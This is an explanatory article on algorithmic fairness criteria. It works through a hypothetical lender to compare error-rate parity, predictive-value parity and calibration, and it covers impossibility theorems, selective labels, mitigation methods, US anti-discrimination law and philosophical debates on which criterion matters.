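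An auditor can respond by checking more subgroups, as multicalibration does for scores, but many will soon be too small for precise error-rate estimates. The laboratory had only 60 Black women among its volunteers, and the standard error of their FPR was 2.6 points. Ten yes/no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, while group B has only 420 creditworthy members. An auditor therefore has to choose which subgroups to check, and a decision-maker who knows the list can shift the inequality to unchecked subgroups.

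### Outcomes that nobody observes

Calculating any of the TPRs so far requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. But the lender observes repayment only for applicants who got a loan, a problem known as selective labels.

An auditor can calculate PPV from the lender's ordinary records. Under the exact-parity rule, the lender made 350 loans to group B and 255 borrowers repaid, which gives a PPV of 0.729. The TPR of 0.607 also depends on 165 creditworthy people the lender refused, and its records do not identify them. If the auditor leaves out everyone without a recorded outcome, only accepted people remain, and any lending rule would pass the test. The TPR would be 100% in both groups (255/255 in group B and 510/510 in group A), and so would the FPR.

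In detention decisions, courts see whether released defendants reoffend, but not whether detained ones would have. An auditor can then calculate the false omission rate (FOR), but not the positive predictive value (PPV) or the error rates. ProPublica could calculate all four rates for COMPAS because it tested risk labels rather than detention decisions, and many defendants labeled higher-risk were free long enough to reoffend. The National Physical Laboratory avoided the problem in its facial recognition test by recruiting volunteers whose identities it knew. In a real search, the police often cannot tell whether the person they are looking for is in the database.

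The lender could offer to fill the gap with its own scores. If these are calibrated, adding up the scores of the 650 refused applicants in group B gives the right number of would-be repayers, 165. But nobody can check these scores against repayment records, because the refused applicants never got loans. If the lender claimed that all 650 had a 10% chance of repaying, the estimate would fall to 65 and the group's TPR would appear to be 0.797 instead of 0.607.

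### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept some refused applicants at random and record whether they repay. Suppose the lender follows the exact-parity rule but also lends to a random tenth of those it would refuse, 65 people in group B and 30 in group A. On average, about 17 of the 65 and 7 of the 30 would repay. After allowing for chance, an auditor could estimate the TPR at roughly 0.52 to 0.73 in group B and 0.82 to 0.95 in group A, enough to show a real gap. The extra loans would cost the lender about 48 units, a tenth of its profit, and most of the people who received them would default. Courts would find it harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random.

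When cases are assigned to decision-makers roughly at random, differences in strictness can replace the experiment. Suppose three loan officers each receive a random share of group B's applicants. They accept 30%, 50% and 70% of them, and 77%, 66% and 56% of their borrowers, respectively, repay. A straight line through these points suggests that about 40% would repay if an officer accepted everyone, close to the true base rate of 42%. For the officer who uses the 0.5 threshold and accepts 50%, dividing the share of applicants who got a loan and repaid it by this estimate gives a TPR of 0.83, compared with a true value of 0.786.

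Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), a study of New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. They extrapolated from the more lenient judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, to estimate the average risk of misconduct for white and Black defendants. They then compared release rates for defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, as separation requires. About two thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained. The result depends on the extrapolation, because no real judge releases everyone.

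Without random assignment, an auditor can still calculate the highest and lowest TPR consistent with the records. This range depends on what the auditor assumes about the refused applicants, as the exact-parity rule shows.

| Assumption about refused applicants | TPR, group A | TPR, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 to 1 | 0.28 to 1 |
| They repay no more often than accepted applicants in their group | 0.70 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 |
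| Between 10% and 40% of them would repay in each group | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

Only the last assumption is strong enough to show that group B has the lower TPR, and the margin is narrow. If as few as 5% of group B's refused applicants might have repaid, the group's TPR could be as high as 0.89 and the two ranges would overlap. An auditor could support the assumption with outside evidence, such as how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

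## Why can separation and sufficiency not both hold?

If base rates differ between groups, no decision rule that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can satisfy both sufficiency (equal predictive values) and separation (equal error rates). An auditor who knew every applicant's outcome might want to require both, because equal predictive values would give a decision the same meaning in every group, and testing for equal error rates would expose a threshold raised for one group.

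### The proof for decisions

The proof starts from the formula for PPV given earlier, with p for a group's base rate:

PPV = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)).

The conflict is easier to see in odds, which divide the number of borrowers who repay by the number who default:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and neither rate is zero, then TPR/FPR is also the same for both. But p/(1 − p) is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher PPV. For the example lender, p/(1 − p) is 1.38 in group A and 0.72 in group B, so under any rule with equal error rates, the odds that an approved borrower repays are 1.9 times as high in group A. The proof does not depend on how the lender scores people or where it sets its thresholds, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this result unless it makes no mistakes.

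Chouldechova rearranged the same formula to show that when PPVs are equal, FPR/TPR must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. For this lender, it must again be 1.9 times as high. Under the exact-parity rule, the ratio is 0.51 in group A and 0.27 in group B.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average added time for people who do not reoffend differs between two groups by that amount times the difference in FPR. With ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, if the higher-risk label added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about 2.6 months more added time, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

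### Rules that escape the proof

If base rates are equal, p/(1 − p) is the same in both groups and the conflict disappears. If they differ, a few unusual rules still pass some or all of the tests:

| Rule, applied to both groups | Equal TPR and FPR | Equal PPV | Equal FOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all repayers and no defaulters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept the same share of repayers in each group, and no defaulters | Yes | Yes | No |
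| Refuse everyone | Yes | Undefined | No |
| Accept everyone | Yes | No | Undefined |
| Accept all defaulters and no repayers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows that a lender that never lends to a defaulter can satisfy both PPV parity and separation, even if it refuses some repayers. If it does refuse some, full sufficiency fails because they make up a larger share of refused applicants in the group with the higher base rate.

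The proof in *Classification* does not account for the case in the last row. It assumes a non-zero FPR to exclude perfect predictions, but a rule that is always wrong has an FPR of 1 and satisfies both criteria. Swapping that rule's labels would make every prediction correct.

The conflict is small when a rule is nearly perfect. If the lender had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% in both groups, the PPVs would be 0.993 and 0.986.

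Outcomes with more than two values allow further exceptions. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) gives an example, restated here in terms of loans. Each borrower owes three payments, and the outcome is which ones they make. People in one group make each payment with probability 1/2, and people in the other with probability 1/4.

A predictor that outputs only the number of payments a person will make satisfies both separation and sufficiency. Separation holds because the exact pattern of payments determines the number, so group membership gives no further information about it. Sufficiency holds if, among people with the same number of payments, each pattern is as likely in one group as in the other. The number does not reveal the whole pattern, but a lender would have to know it in advance without error, and no lender does.

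### The result for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes/no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated by group.
- People with the positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
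- People with the negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The two conditions on averages are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

The proof follows from a fact about calibrated scores mentioned earlier, that they add up to the number of people in the group who would repay. The points that go to defaulters must therefore equal the points by which repayers fall short of a perfect score of 1. In the example, this total is 170 in each group:

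| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of defaulters | 170/420 = 0.405 | 170/580 = 0.293 |
| Average shortfall of repayers | 170/580 = 0.293 | 170/420 = 0.405 |
| Average score of repayers | 0.707 | 0.595 |

A different calibrated score could change the totals. Group A's total would have to be 420/580 of group B's to give defaulters the same average in both groups, and 580/420 of group B's to give repayers the same average. Both conditions can hold only if both totals are zero, so every repayer would have to score 1 and every defaulter 0.

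Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect.

Neither result rules out combining a calibrated score with decisions that satisfy separation, as mentioned earlier. When the example lender uses lotteries at 0.5 to satisfy equalized odds, its scores are still calibrated, but its decisions have a PPV of 0.797 in group A and 0.673 in group B. Knowing an applicant's group therefore helps predict repayment for someone who knows only that the applicant was accepted, but not for someone who knows the applicant's score. *Classification* notes that its proof does not cover such combinations.

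### What equal opportunity costs in PPV

Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, but meeting it can also make the groups' PPVs diverge. In this table, group A's threshold stays at 0.5, and each rule except the common threshold sets group B's threshold to match one of group A's figures.

| Rule | Accepted | PPV | FOR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.5 | 70% | 0.729 | 0.233 | 0.879 | 0.452 |
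| Group B, exact parity | 35% | 0.729 | 0.254 | 0.607 | 0.164 |
| Group B, common threshold | 50% | 0.660 | 0.180 | 0.786 | 0.293 |
| Group B, equal opportunity | 63% | 0.585 | 0.137 | 0.879 | 0.451 |
| Group B, equal acceptance rates | 70% | 0.557 | 0.100 | 0.929 | 0.534 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender accepts most group B applicants who score 0.3 but no group A applicants with that score. As a result, 41% of group B's borrowers default, compared with 27% of group A's. If the lender instead equalised the TPRs by refusing 109 more group A applicants, the PPVs would still differ, at 0.771 and 0.660.

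A lower PPV can damage a group's reputation. *Classification* describes a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another to reach equal hiring rates. The carelessly hired employees perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record. The example lender does not choose carelessly under equal opportunity, but people who later compare the groups' default rates may not know that it used different thresholds.

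Equal opportunity also leaves acceptance rates unequal, at 63% and 70%. Many researchers treat equal acceptance rates as a third criterion, called independence or demographic parity. The lender can meet it by lowering group B's threshold to 0.3, but creditworthy people in group B are then more likely to get a loan than those in group A.

Independence conflicts with both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ. As shown earlier, sufficiency makes the gap in acceptance rates at least as large as the gap in base rates, so the acceptance rates cannot be equal. Under separation, they are equal only if the lender is as likely to accept a defaulter as a repayer.

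*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the corresponding results for scores. When base rates differ between groups, a score that satisfies independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, and no score satisfies independence and sufficiency. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness if the groups' data differ, because some further comparison of the groups will always reveal a difference, though that comparison may concern something nobody considers relevant to fairness.

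Independence and separation can both hold when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose that in each of two groups, a lender accepts 80% of people who would pay on time, 50% of those who would pay late and 20% of those who would default. If these three types of borrower make up 40%, 20% and 40% of one group and 30%, 40% and 30% of the other, the lender accepts half of each group.

### How far can the conflict be softened?

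One option is to give up equal FPRs. The example lender can satisfy PPV parity and equal opportunity if it keeps the exact-parity rule for group B and randomly refuses 217 of the 700 group A applicants it would otherwise accept. Both groups then have a PPV of 0.729 and a TPR of 0.607. The lender's profit falls from 480 units to 381, and nobody in group B gains a loan.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar compromise for scores. It proves that calibration is compatible with one constraint on average errors, such as giving repayers the same average score in every group, but with two different constraints only if predictions are perfect.

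Their method makes the scores worse for the group with smaller errors by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration. If nobody can improve the original scores, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors.

Under this compromise, the example lender would have to give 88% of group A the same score of 0.58 to lower the average score of group A's repayers from 0.707 to group B's 0.595. The average score of group A's defaulters would rise from 0.405 to 0.559, further above group B's 0.293. Because 0.58 is above the lender's threshold, everyone with that score would get a loan. Group A's TPR would rise to 0.986, so equalizing the repayers' average scores would more than double the gap in TPR between the groups, from 9 points to 20.

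Pleiss and colleagues found that the results of their method varied in practice:

- When predicting income, they could equalise the average error for high earners between men and women, but the gap for low earners grew.
- When predicting heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older adults on a weighted sum of both kinds of error. The sums were already similar, so little had to change.
- With COMPAS, they could not equalise the average scores of non-reoffenders while keeping calibration. Doing so would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving all of them the group's average.

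A decision-maker can also leave some cases undecided. Canetti and colleagues proved that deferring cases until the groups' remaining scores have the same distribution can equalise PPV, FOR, TPR and FPR among the cases decided. The example lender could defer 200 of group A's 300 applicants at 0.9 and 200 of group B's 300 applicants at 0.1. Each group would then have 800 applicants with the same distribution of scores. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups would have a PPV of 0.660, an FOR of 0.233, a TPR of 0.825 and an FPR of 0.425.

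But someone still has to decide the deferred cases, which here are the lender's easiest. If a reviewer accepts the 200 people at 0.9 and refuses the 200 at 0.1, the result is the same as under the common threshold, including all its gaps. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process cannot equalise all four rates, though people may accept it as fair if the later decisions are very accurate. Deferral can also be a burden, for instance if a defendant waits in jail for another hearing.

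On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues had to defer about a quarter of all cases when they deferred only white defendants or the same share of each race, and 36% when they deferred only Black defendants. As in the lender example, most of these cases had very high or very low scores. Equalising only PPV and FOR required deferring fewer than 20% of cases, mostly with scores in the middle of the scale, but the resulting rule was much stricter on Black defendants.

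Benger and Ligett asked how close a predictor can come to satisfying both criteria. They measured each violation by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The separation violation is the mutual information between score and group once the outcome is known, and the sufficiency violation is the mutual information between outcome and group once the score is known.

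| Score, example lender | Violation of separation | Violation of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for everyone in both groups | 0 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Original score for a random half, one shared score for the rest | 0.028 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Original scores | 0.057 bits | 0 bits |

These three options lie on a straight line. Benger and Ligett prove that the best achievable combinations form a convex curve, so they are never worse than such a line and may be better. Where the curve bends sharply, a small loss on one criterion allows a large improvement in the other. However, the measure averages over everyone, so a serious violation in a small group may barely affect it.

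The curve reaches full sufficiency if the data contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome. Without the group variable, no predictor can satisfy sufficiency if the remaining data reveal too little about group membership. Removing the variable can therefore rule out sufficiency without achieving separation.

### Why a common threshold leaves gaps

A lender that applies one threshold to both groups will generally still have to accept some differences between them. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) assumes that higher scores mean better risks to the same extent in both groups, and that the scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property, as the example lender's do. As explained earlier, the group with the lower base rate then never has the higher acceptance rate, PPV, TPR or FPR at a common threshold. Camp adds that this group's acceptance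 rate, TPR and FPR must be strictly lower unless the threshold accepts or refuses everyone.

Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps in error rates. At least one of these must hold:

- The ratio of the groups' false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of their base rates.
- The ratio of their FPRs is at least as large as the ratio of their shares of people with the negative outcome.

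For the example lender, both limits are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38. At a threshold of 0.5, the ratio of false negative rates is 1.8 and the ratio of false positive rates is 1.5. No common threshold could bring both below 1.38. Some fairness-checking software packages have a recommended range of 0.8 to 1.25 for such ratios. This lender could keep both ratios in that range only by treating people with equal scores differently.

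Camp concludes that these measures have little or no ability to measure unfairness when groups differ in risk. But the theorem does not settle whether creditworthy people in group B have a valid complaint about being refused more often.

### Group-specific thresholds in US law

To satisfy PPV parity or equal opportunity, the example lender has to treat some applicants with the same score differently because of their group. If the groups are races or sexes, US law makes this difficult.

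The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds including race, religion, national origin and sex. Using a threshold of 0.5 for one race and 0.3 for another appears to violate it directly, even if the lender wants to help the second group. Special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, used to give lenders some room to consider group membership.

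In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, narrowed that room with its *Final Rule* (2026), which changed the regulation that implements the Act, effective July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programs. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples.

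The rule also removes most of the Act's legal pressure on a common threshold. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree.

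Employment law is more explicit about thresholds. Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added in 1991, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But the Act also allows disparate-impact claims. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a requirement that excludes Black workers unless it is related to the job.

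In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim explain how disparate impact cases work. Workers usually begin with statistics showing that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs.

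These statistics traditionally compare selection rates, so they are closer to independence than to separation or sufficiency. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of another's. If the example lender were an employer with the same scores, the ratio would be 0.71 under the common threshold, 0.50 under exact parity and 0.90 under equal opportunity. Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test. Courts have ruled against employers who met the rule and for employers who failed it, and they usually also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

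An employer that wants to narrow the gaps can instead look for a better test and apply one cutoff to everyone. Public bodies have a similar reason to avoid race-specific thresholds because of the strict scrutiny mentioned earlier. More accurate predictions can make the differences in error rates small, but under Camp's assumptions at least one of the ratios will stay above its limit.

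## Does being harder to game make separation the better standard?

Raising group B's threshold helps a lender pass some tests based on sufficiency, but it widens the gap in true positive rates (TPRs). It is tempting to conclude that separation is the fairer standard. The argument has three parts:

1. Excluding creditworthy members of one group costs a lender less under a sufficiency test than under a separation test.
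2. Passing a separation test is therefore better evidence that the lender has not excluded them.
3. Fairness therefore consists in separation, and any rule that violates it is unfair.

Cutting group B's TPR to 0.607 costs the example lender 6 units of profit under sufficiency and 33 under equal opportunity, which supports the claim about cost. The comparison assumes that the auditor knows who would have repaid, and that the lender cannot choose its applicants or redefine repayment.

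A test that is hard to game lets fewer dishonest lenders pass, but it may still fail honest ones, so the claim about evidence is only half right. The single-threshold rule leaves a TPR gap of 9.4 percentage points even without manipulation. When base rates differ, a lender that passes has probably lowered group B's threshold.

Being harder to game does not make separation the right definition of fairness. A supervised exam is harder to cheat on than a take-home essay, but that does not settle what students ought to learn. Equal acceptance rates are in some ways even harder to game than separation, because an auditor can check them without knowing any outcomes. But Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even a predictor that made no mistakes would produce unequal acceptance rates when base rates differ between groups.

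The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes measures that are constitutive of unfairness, where a gap between groups is itself unfair, from measures that are only suggestive of it, where a gap is a reason to look for unfairness.

*Appearing unfair in the wrong direction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that qualified people's chances of selection are a better indicator of fairness than the success rate of those selected, though harder to observe. Its imaginary employer rejects 15% of good candidates from one species, the Bleebles, and 30% from another, the Gleebles. But 46% of the Gleebles it hires do bad work, against 23% of the Bleebles, so a customer would think that Gleebles had faced an easier standard. This shows why success rates mislead, but a gap in qualified candidates' chances does not show a double standard either, because the example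 lender's single threshold also produces a lower TPR and a lower positive predictive value (PPV) in group B.

### Equal scores should mean the same thing

If a score of 0.7 meant different chances of repayment in groups A and B, a lender that read it as a 70% chance for everyone would misjudge some people because of their group. Hedden argues that calibration by group may therefore be necessary for fairness, and that no other statistical criterion is.

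Hedden supports the negative part of this claim with an example. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method has better expected accuracy.

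In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
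| False omission rate (FOR) | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The algorithm violates all eleven criteria that Hedden considers except calibration, even though base rates are equal. The example does not have to be realistic, because a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it.

This argument defends sufficiency only as calibration of the score, because the example rules out equal PPV and equal FOR along with equal error rates. A lender can equalise PPV and FOR by moving thresholds, so nobody who accepts the argument can cite their equality as proof that a lender is fair.

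Hedden also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of decisions based on it. The example lender uses the same calibrated scores under its single-threshold, exact-parity and equal-opportunity rules, so its predictions are equally fair under all three. Hedden says that using different thresholds for different groups might be unfair, but might also be a way to respond to injustice in society. If group B has suffered such injustice, that could justify the equal-opportunity rule, but hardly the exact-parity rule, which takes loans away from group B.

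In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), Long argues specifically against equal FPRs with the example of a teacher who grades papers from different sections of a class. The sections may have different FPRs, but if a paper would get the same grade in any section, no student has a reason to prefer another one. Long thinks fairness depends on proper thresholds, which weigh the harm from mistakes equally for each group. If mistakes hurt one group more, its threshold may have to differ.

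By this standard, the single-threshold rule is fair if mistakes harm both groups equally. The exact-parity rule is unfair because it is stricter with group B applicants who score 0.5 than with group A applicants who have the same score. Similarly, the equal-opportunity rule is stricter with group A applicants who score 0.3.

### Are rooms like races?

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, reply that Hedden and Long use groups with no social importance. A fair algorithm may violate separation between two rooms, but it does not follow that one could violate it between races. This reply limits what the coin example proves, but showing that separation is necessary for races takes a further argument.

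A second reply is that predictions about people differ from predictions about coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper that makes this argument, by Viganò and colleagues, including Hertweck. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while predictions about people usually rest on data about other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that group criteria may matter for such predictions even if they do not matter for coins. Hedden has a version with real behaviour, such as loan defaults, in which a random draw again assigns people to rooms. But each score in that version still equals the person's true probability, so it does not fully answer the objection.

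Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a job market in which past sexism has left men more likely to be qualified. An employer's judgement that an applicant is qualified is then more likely to be correct for men than for women. Many people don't think fairness requires correcting this difference afterwards, yet some of them consider a similar difference in criminal risk scores unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the two cases should be treated alike, but less sure which judgement to give up. The example applies most directly to yes/no judgements, where Hedden also rejects equal predictive values as a requirement.

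The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes a way to keep both criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an auditor would match people who are alike in everything except group membership, then compare predictive values and error rates. Suppose the score captures everything relevant about the example lender's applicants. Once each group A applicant is matched with a group B applicant who has the same score, the single-threshold rule passes both tests. The exact-parity and equal-opportunity rules fail because they treat matched applicants differently. But if the lender had deliberately made the score coarse, matching on it would hide the manipulation.

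Some scholars also deny that race can be separated from the traits associated with it. Loi and colleagues raise a related objection to Beigang's example of an algorithm that has a higher FPR for one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people and the group is younger. Beigang considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group, but Loi and colleagues consider it unfair because the group bears more of the mistakes, whatever their cause.

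### What creditworthy applicants can claim

Because a lender can't be certain who will repay, it refuses loans to some creditworthy people. Under the single-threshold rule, it refuses 12% of creditworthy people in group A and 21% in group B. Defenders of separation hold that this burden should fall equally on both groups.

The lender can answer that it refuses all applicants with a score of 0.3 alike because it cannot tell which of them would repay. But some groups have fewer ways to prove their reliability, which David Gray Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, for instance, so poor people who would repay have trouble showing it. In the example, 47% of creditworthy people in group A have a score of 0.9, compared with only 21% in group B.

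Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which equal predictive values conceal a large difference in how qualified people fare. A professor's exam gives these grades to 100 women and 100 men:

| | Prepared women | Unprepared women | Prepared men | Unprepared men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Grade C | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

About three quarters of the men who get an A are prepared, as are about three quarters of the women, and a C is about equally reliable for both sexes. But 58% of prepared men get a C, compared with 9% of prepared women.

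Hellman argues that predictive values concern what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but wrongly convicting someone of a crime is a worse mistake than wrongly holding them liable.

Decision-makers should therefore weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way for every group. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate (FNR) across groups as a sign of whether they do. Separation instead requires each rate to be equal across groups.

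| Group and rule | FPR | FNR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.121 | 3.7 |
| Group B, common threshold | 0.293 | 0.214 | 1.4 |
| Group B, exact parity | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.4 |
| Group B, equal opportunity | 0.451 | 0.121 | 3.7 |

The single-threshold lender seems to worry more about refusing good borrowers in group A than in group B. Hellman warns that this can be misleading because the ratio also depends on base rates. A difference in the ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, but it is not unfair in itself.

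It gives the lender two things to investigate: whether the data, such as arrest records, are accurate, and whether the decision compounds an earlier injustice. For example, if victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer for it again.

On this view, the single-threshold rule is a reason to investigate why group B repays less often. The exact-parity rule is more suspicious, and an investigation would find a double standard. The equal-opportunity rule does not arouse suspicion, but it too requires stronger evidence from one group than from the other. Hellman counts this as disparate treatment when the groups are races. She prefers to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other traits are relevant for each group.

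### Different views of what people deserve

Loi and colleagues try to explain when fairness requires each criterion. Their principle, fair equality of chances, applies to procedures that aim at a just result but sometimes miss it. Let J be whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, U the benefit or harm a person receives, and G a socially important group. A procedure is fair only if people with the same J can expect the same U, whatever their group:

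E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j), for all groups g and g′ and every value j.

The principle becomes separation if the true outcome Y justifies different treatment and the decision D is the benefit. Suppose a city gives cash to families to keep children in school, and justice requires helping exactly the children who would otherwise leave. Among children who would leave, the chance of help should then be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay. Loi and colleagues admit that this has a counterintuitive result, because if Black children are more likely to leave school, those who get no cash will be at greater risk of leaving than White children who get none.

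Swapping the roles of Y and D gives sufficiency. In an example from Loi and colleagues, a company lets amateurs drive a racing car and advises against it if their risk of a fatal crash is too high. Suppose people who ignore the warning have a weaker claim to survive. Survival is then the benefit and the company's advice justifies differences in it, so drivers given the same advice should be equally likely to survive in every group. Loi and colleagues call this moral theory ad hoc, so their support for sufficiency is weaker than their support for separation.

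Applied to the example lender, the principle can favour any of the three rules:

| What justifies a difference | What benefits the applicant | What fairness requires | Closest of the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they would repay | Getting a loan | Equal TPR and FPR | Equal opportunity |
| Whether they would repay | Getting a loan and repaying it | Equal TPR | Equal opportunity |
| The lender's decision | Being able to repay | Equal PPV and FOR | Exact parity |
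| Their score | Getting a loan | Equal chances at each score | Single threshold |

The exact-parity rule fits best if borrowers treat approval as advice that they can afford the loan. Under the equal-opportunity rule, that advice would be wrong more often in group B. The single-threshold rule fits if a loan should depend on the evidence available when the lender decides.

The choice between these rows has to be based on a theory of justice, and a lender free to choose its own theory could defend whichever rule it liked. The principle is also only a necessary condition for fairness, so meeting it would not excuse a lender that raised a threshold to exclude people.

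### When is an uncalibrated score unfair?

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) reach a similar conclusion by asking whether a score makes a socially important group worse off. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and compare two cases.

Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If they have a probability p of liking a film, watching it has an expected value of 2p − 1, so they should watch if p is above 0.5. Ann can follow this rule, but Bob's scores sometimes lead him to watch films he will probably dislike or skip ones he would probably enjoy. Men are therefore worse off, and the recommender discriminates against them.

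Equal error rates would not solve this problem. Suppose the scores lead men and women to watch the same number of films they should have skipped. If men have a 10% chance of liking those films and women a 40% chance, each film leaves men worse off by 0.8 on average and women by only 0.2.

In the other case, a judge uses calibrated scores but sets different thresholds for men and women to equalise error rates. The resulting "high risk" and "low risk" labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same expected harm, so the uncalibrated labels do not discriminate. This comparison leaves out people who would reoffend. If women are less likely than men to reoffend, a larger share of all women than of all men would still suffer the harm.

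The difference is that Ann and Bob use the score to make choices for themselves, while the judge uses it to make decisions about other people. The example lender is more like the judge. If the only harm is refusing a creditworthy person, the equal-opportunity rule does this harm equally often in both groups, while the exact-parity rule does it more than three times as often in group B as in group A. The single-threshold rule also refuses creditworthy people more often in group B, though that counts as discrimination only if it happens because of their group. Applicants who used their scores to decide whether they could afford a loan would need calibrated scores, and all three rules leave the scores calibrated.

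### Judging the thresholds directly

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors reject both statistics as definitions of fairness, because equal error rates can hurt the groups they are meant to protect and a calibrated score can still be used for redlining. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an abstract posted on Andrew Gelman's blog, Goel argues that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly.

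The case for a common threshold rests on the applicants closest to it. If the lender refuses group B applicants who score 0.5 and accepts group A applicants who score 0.3, it turns away better risks to accept worse ones. As Loi and Heitz explain, a common threshold on calibrated scores avoids this and satisfies the economic definition of non-discrimination, provided that mistakes cost the same in each group.

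If they do not, the same reasoning can justify different thresholds. Suppose a wrongful refusal is worse for people in group B because no other lender will serve them. A threshold of 0.3 is right for group B if wrongly refusing someone is 7/3 times as bad as wrongly lending to them, since 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3. If refusals are worse than that, the lender should accept all 200 group B applicants who score 0.3, not just the 131 needed to equalise TPRs. The reason for treating group B more leniently would then be the greater harm of refusal, rather than equal TPRs.

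The exact-parity rule would need the opposite justification, that defaults do more harm in group B than in group A. Without that justification, it treats people with equal risk differently for no gain. The single-threshold rule is the best of the three when costs are the same for both groups, as long as the scores use the available information well.

Outsiders can rarely check that last condition, because they would need access to the lender's scoring method. Camp notes that practitioners still commonly use error rates to look for bias, despite well-known objections.

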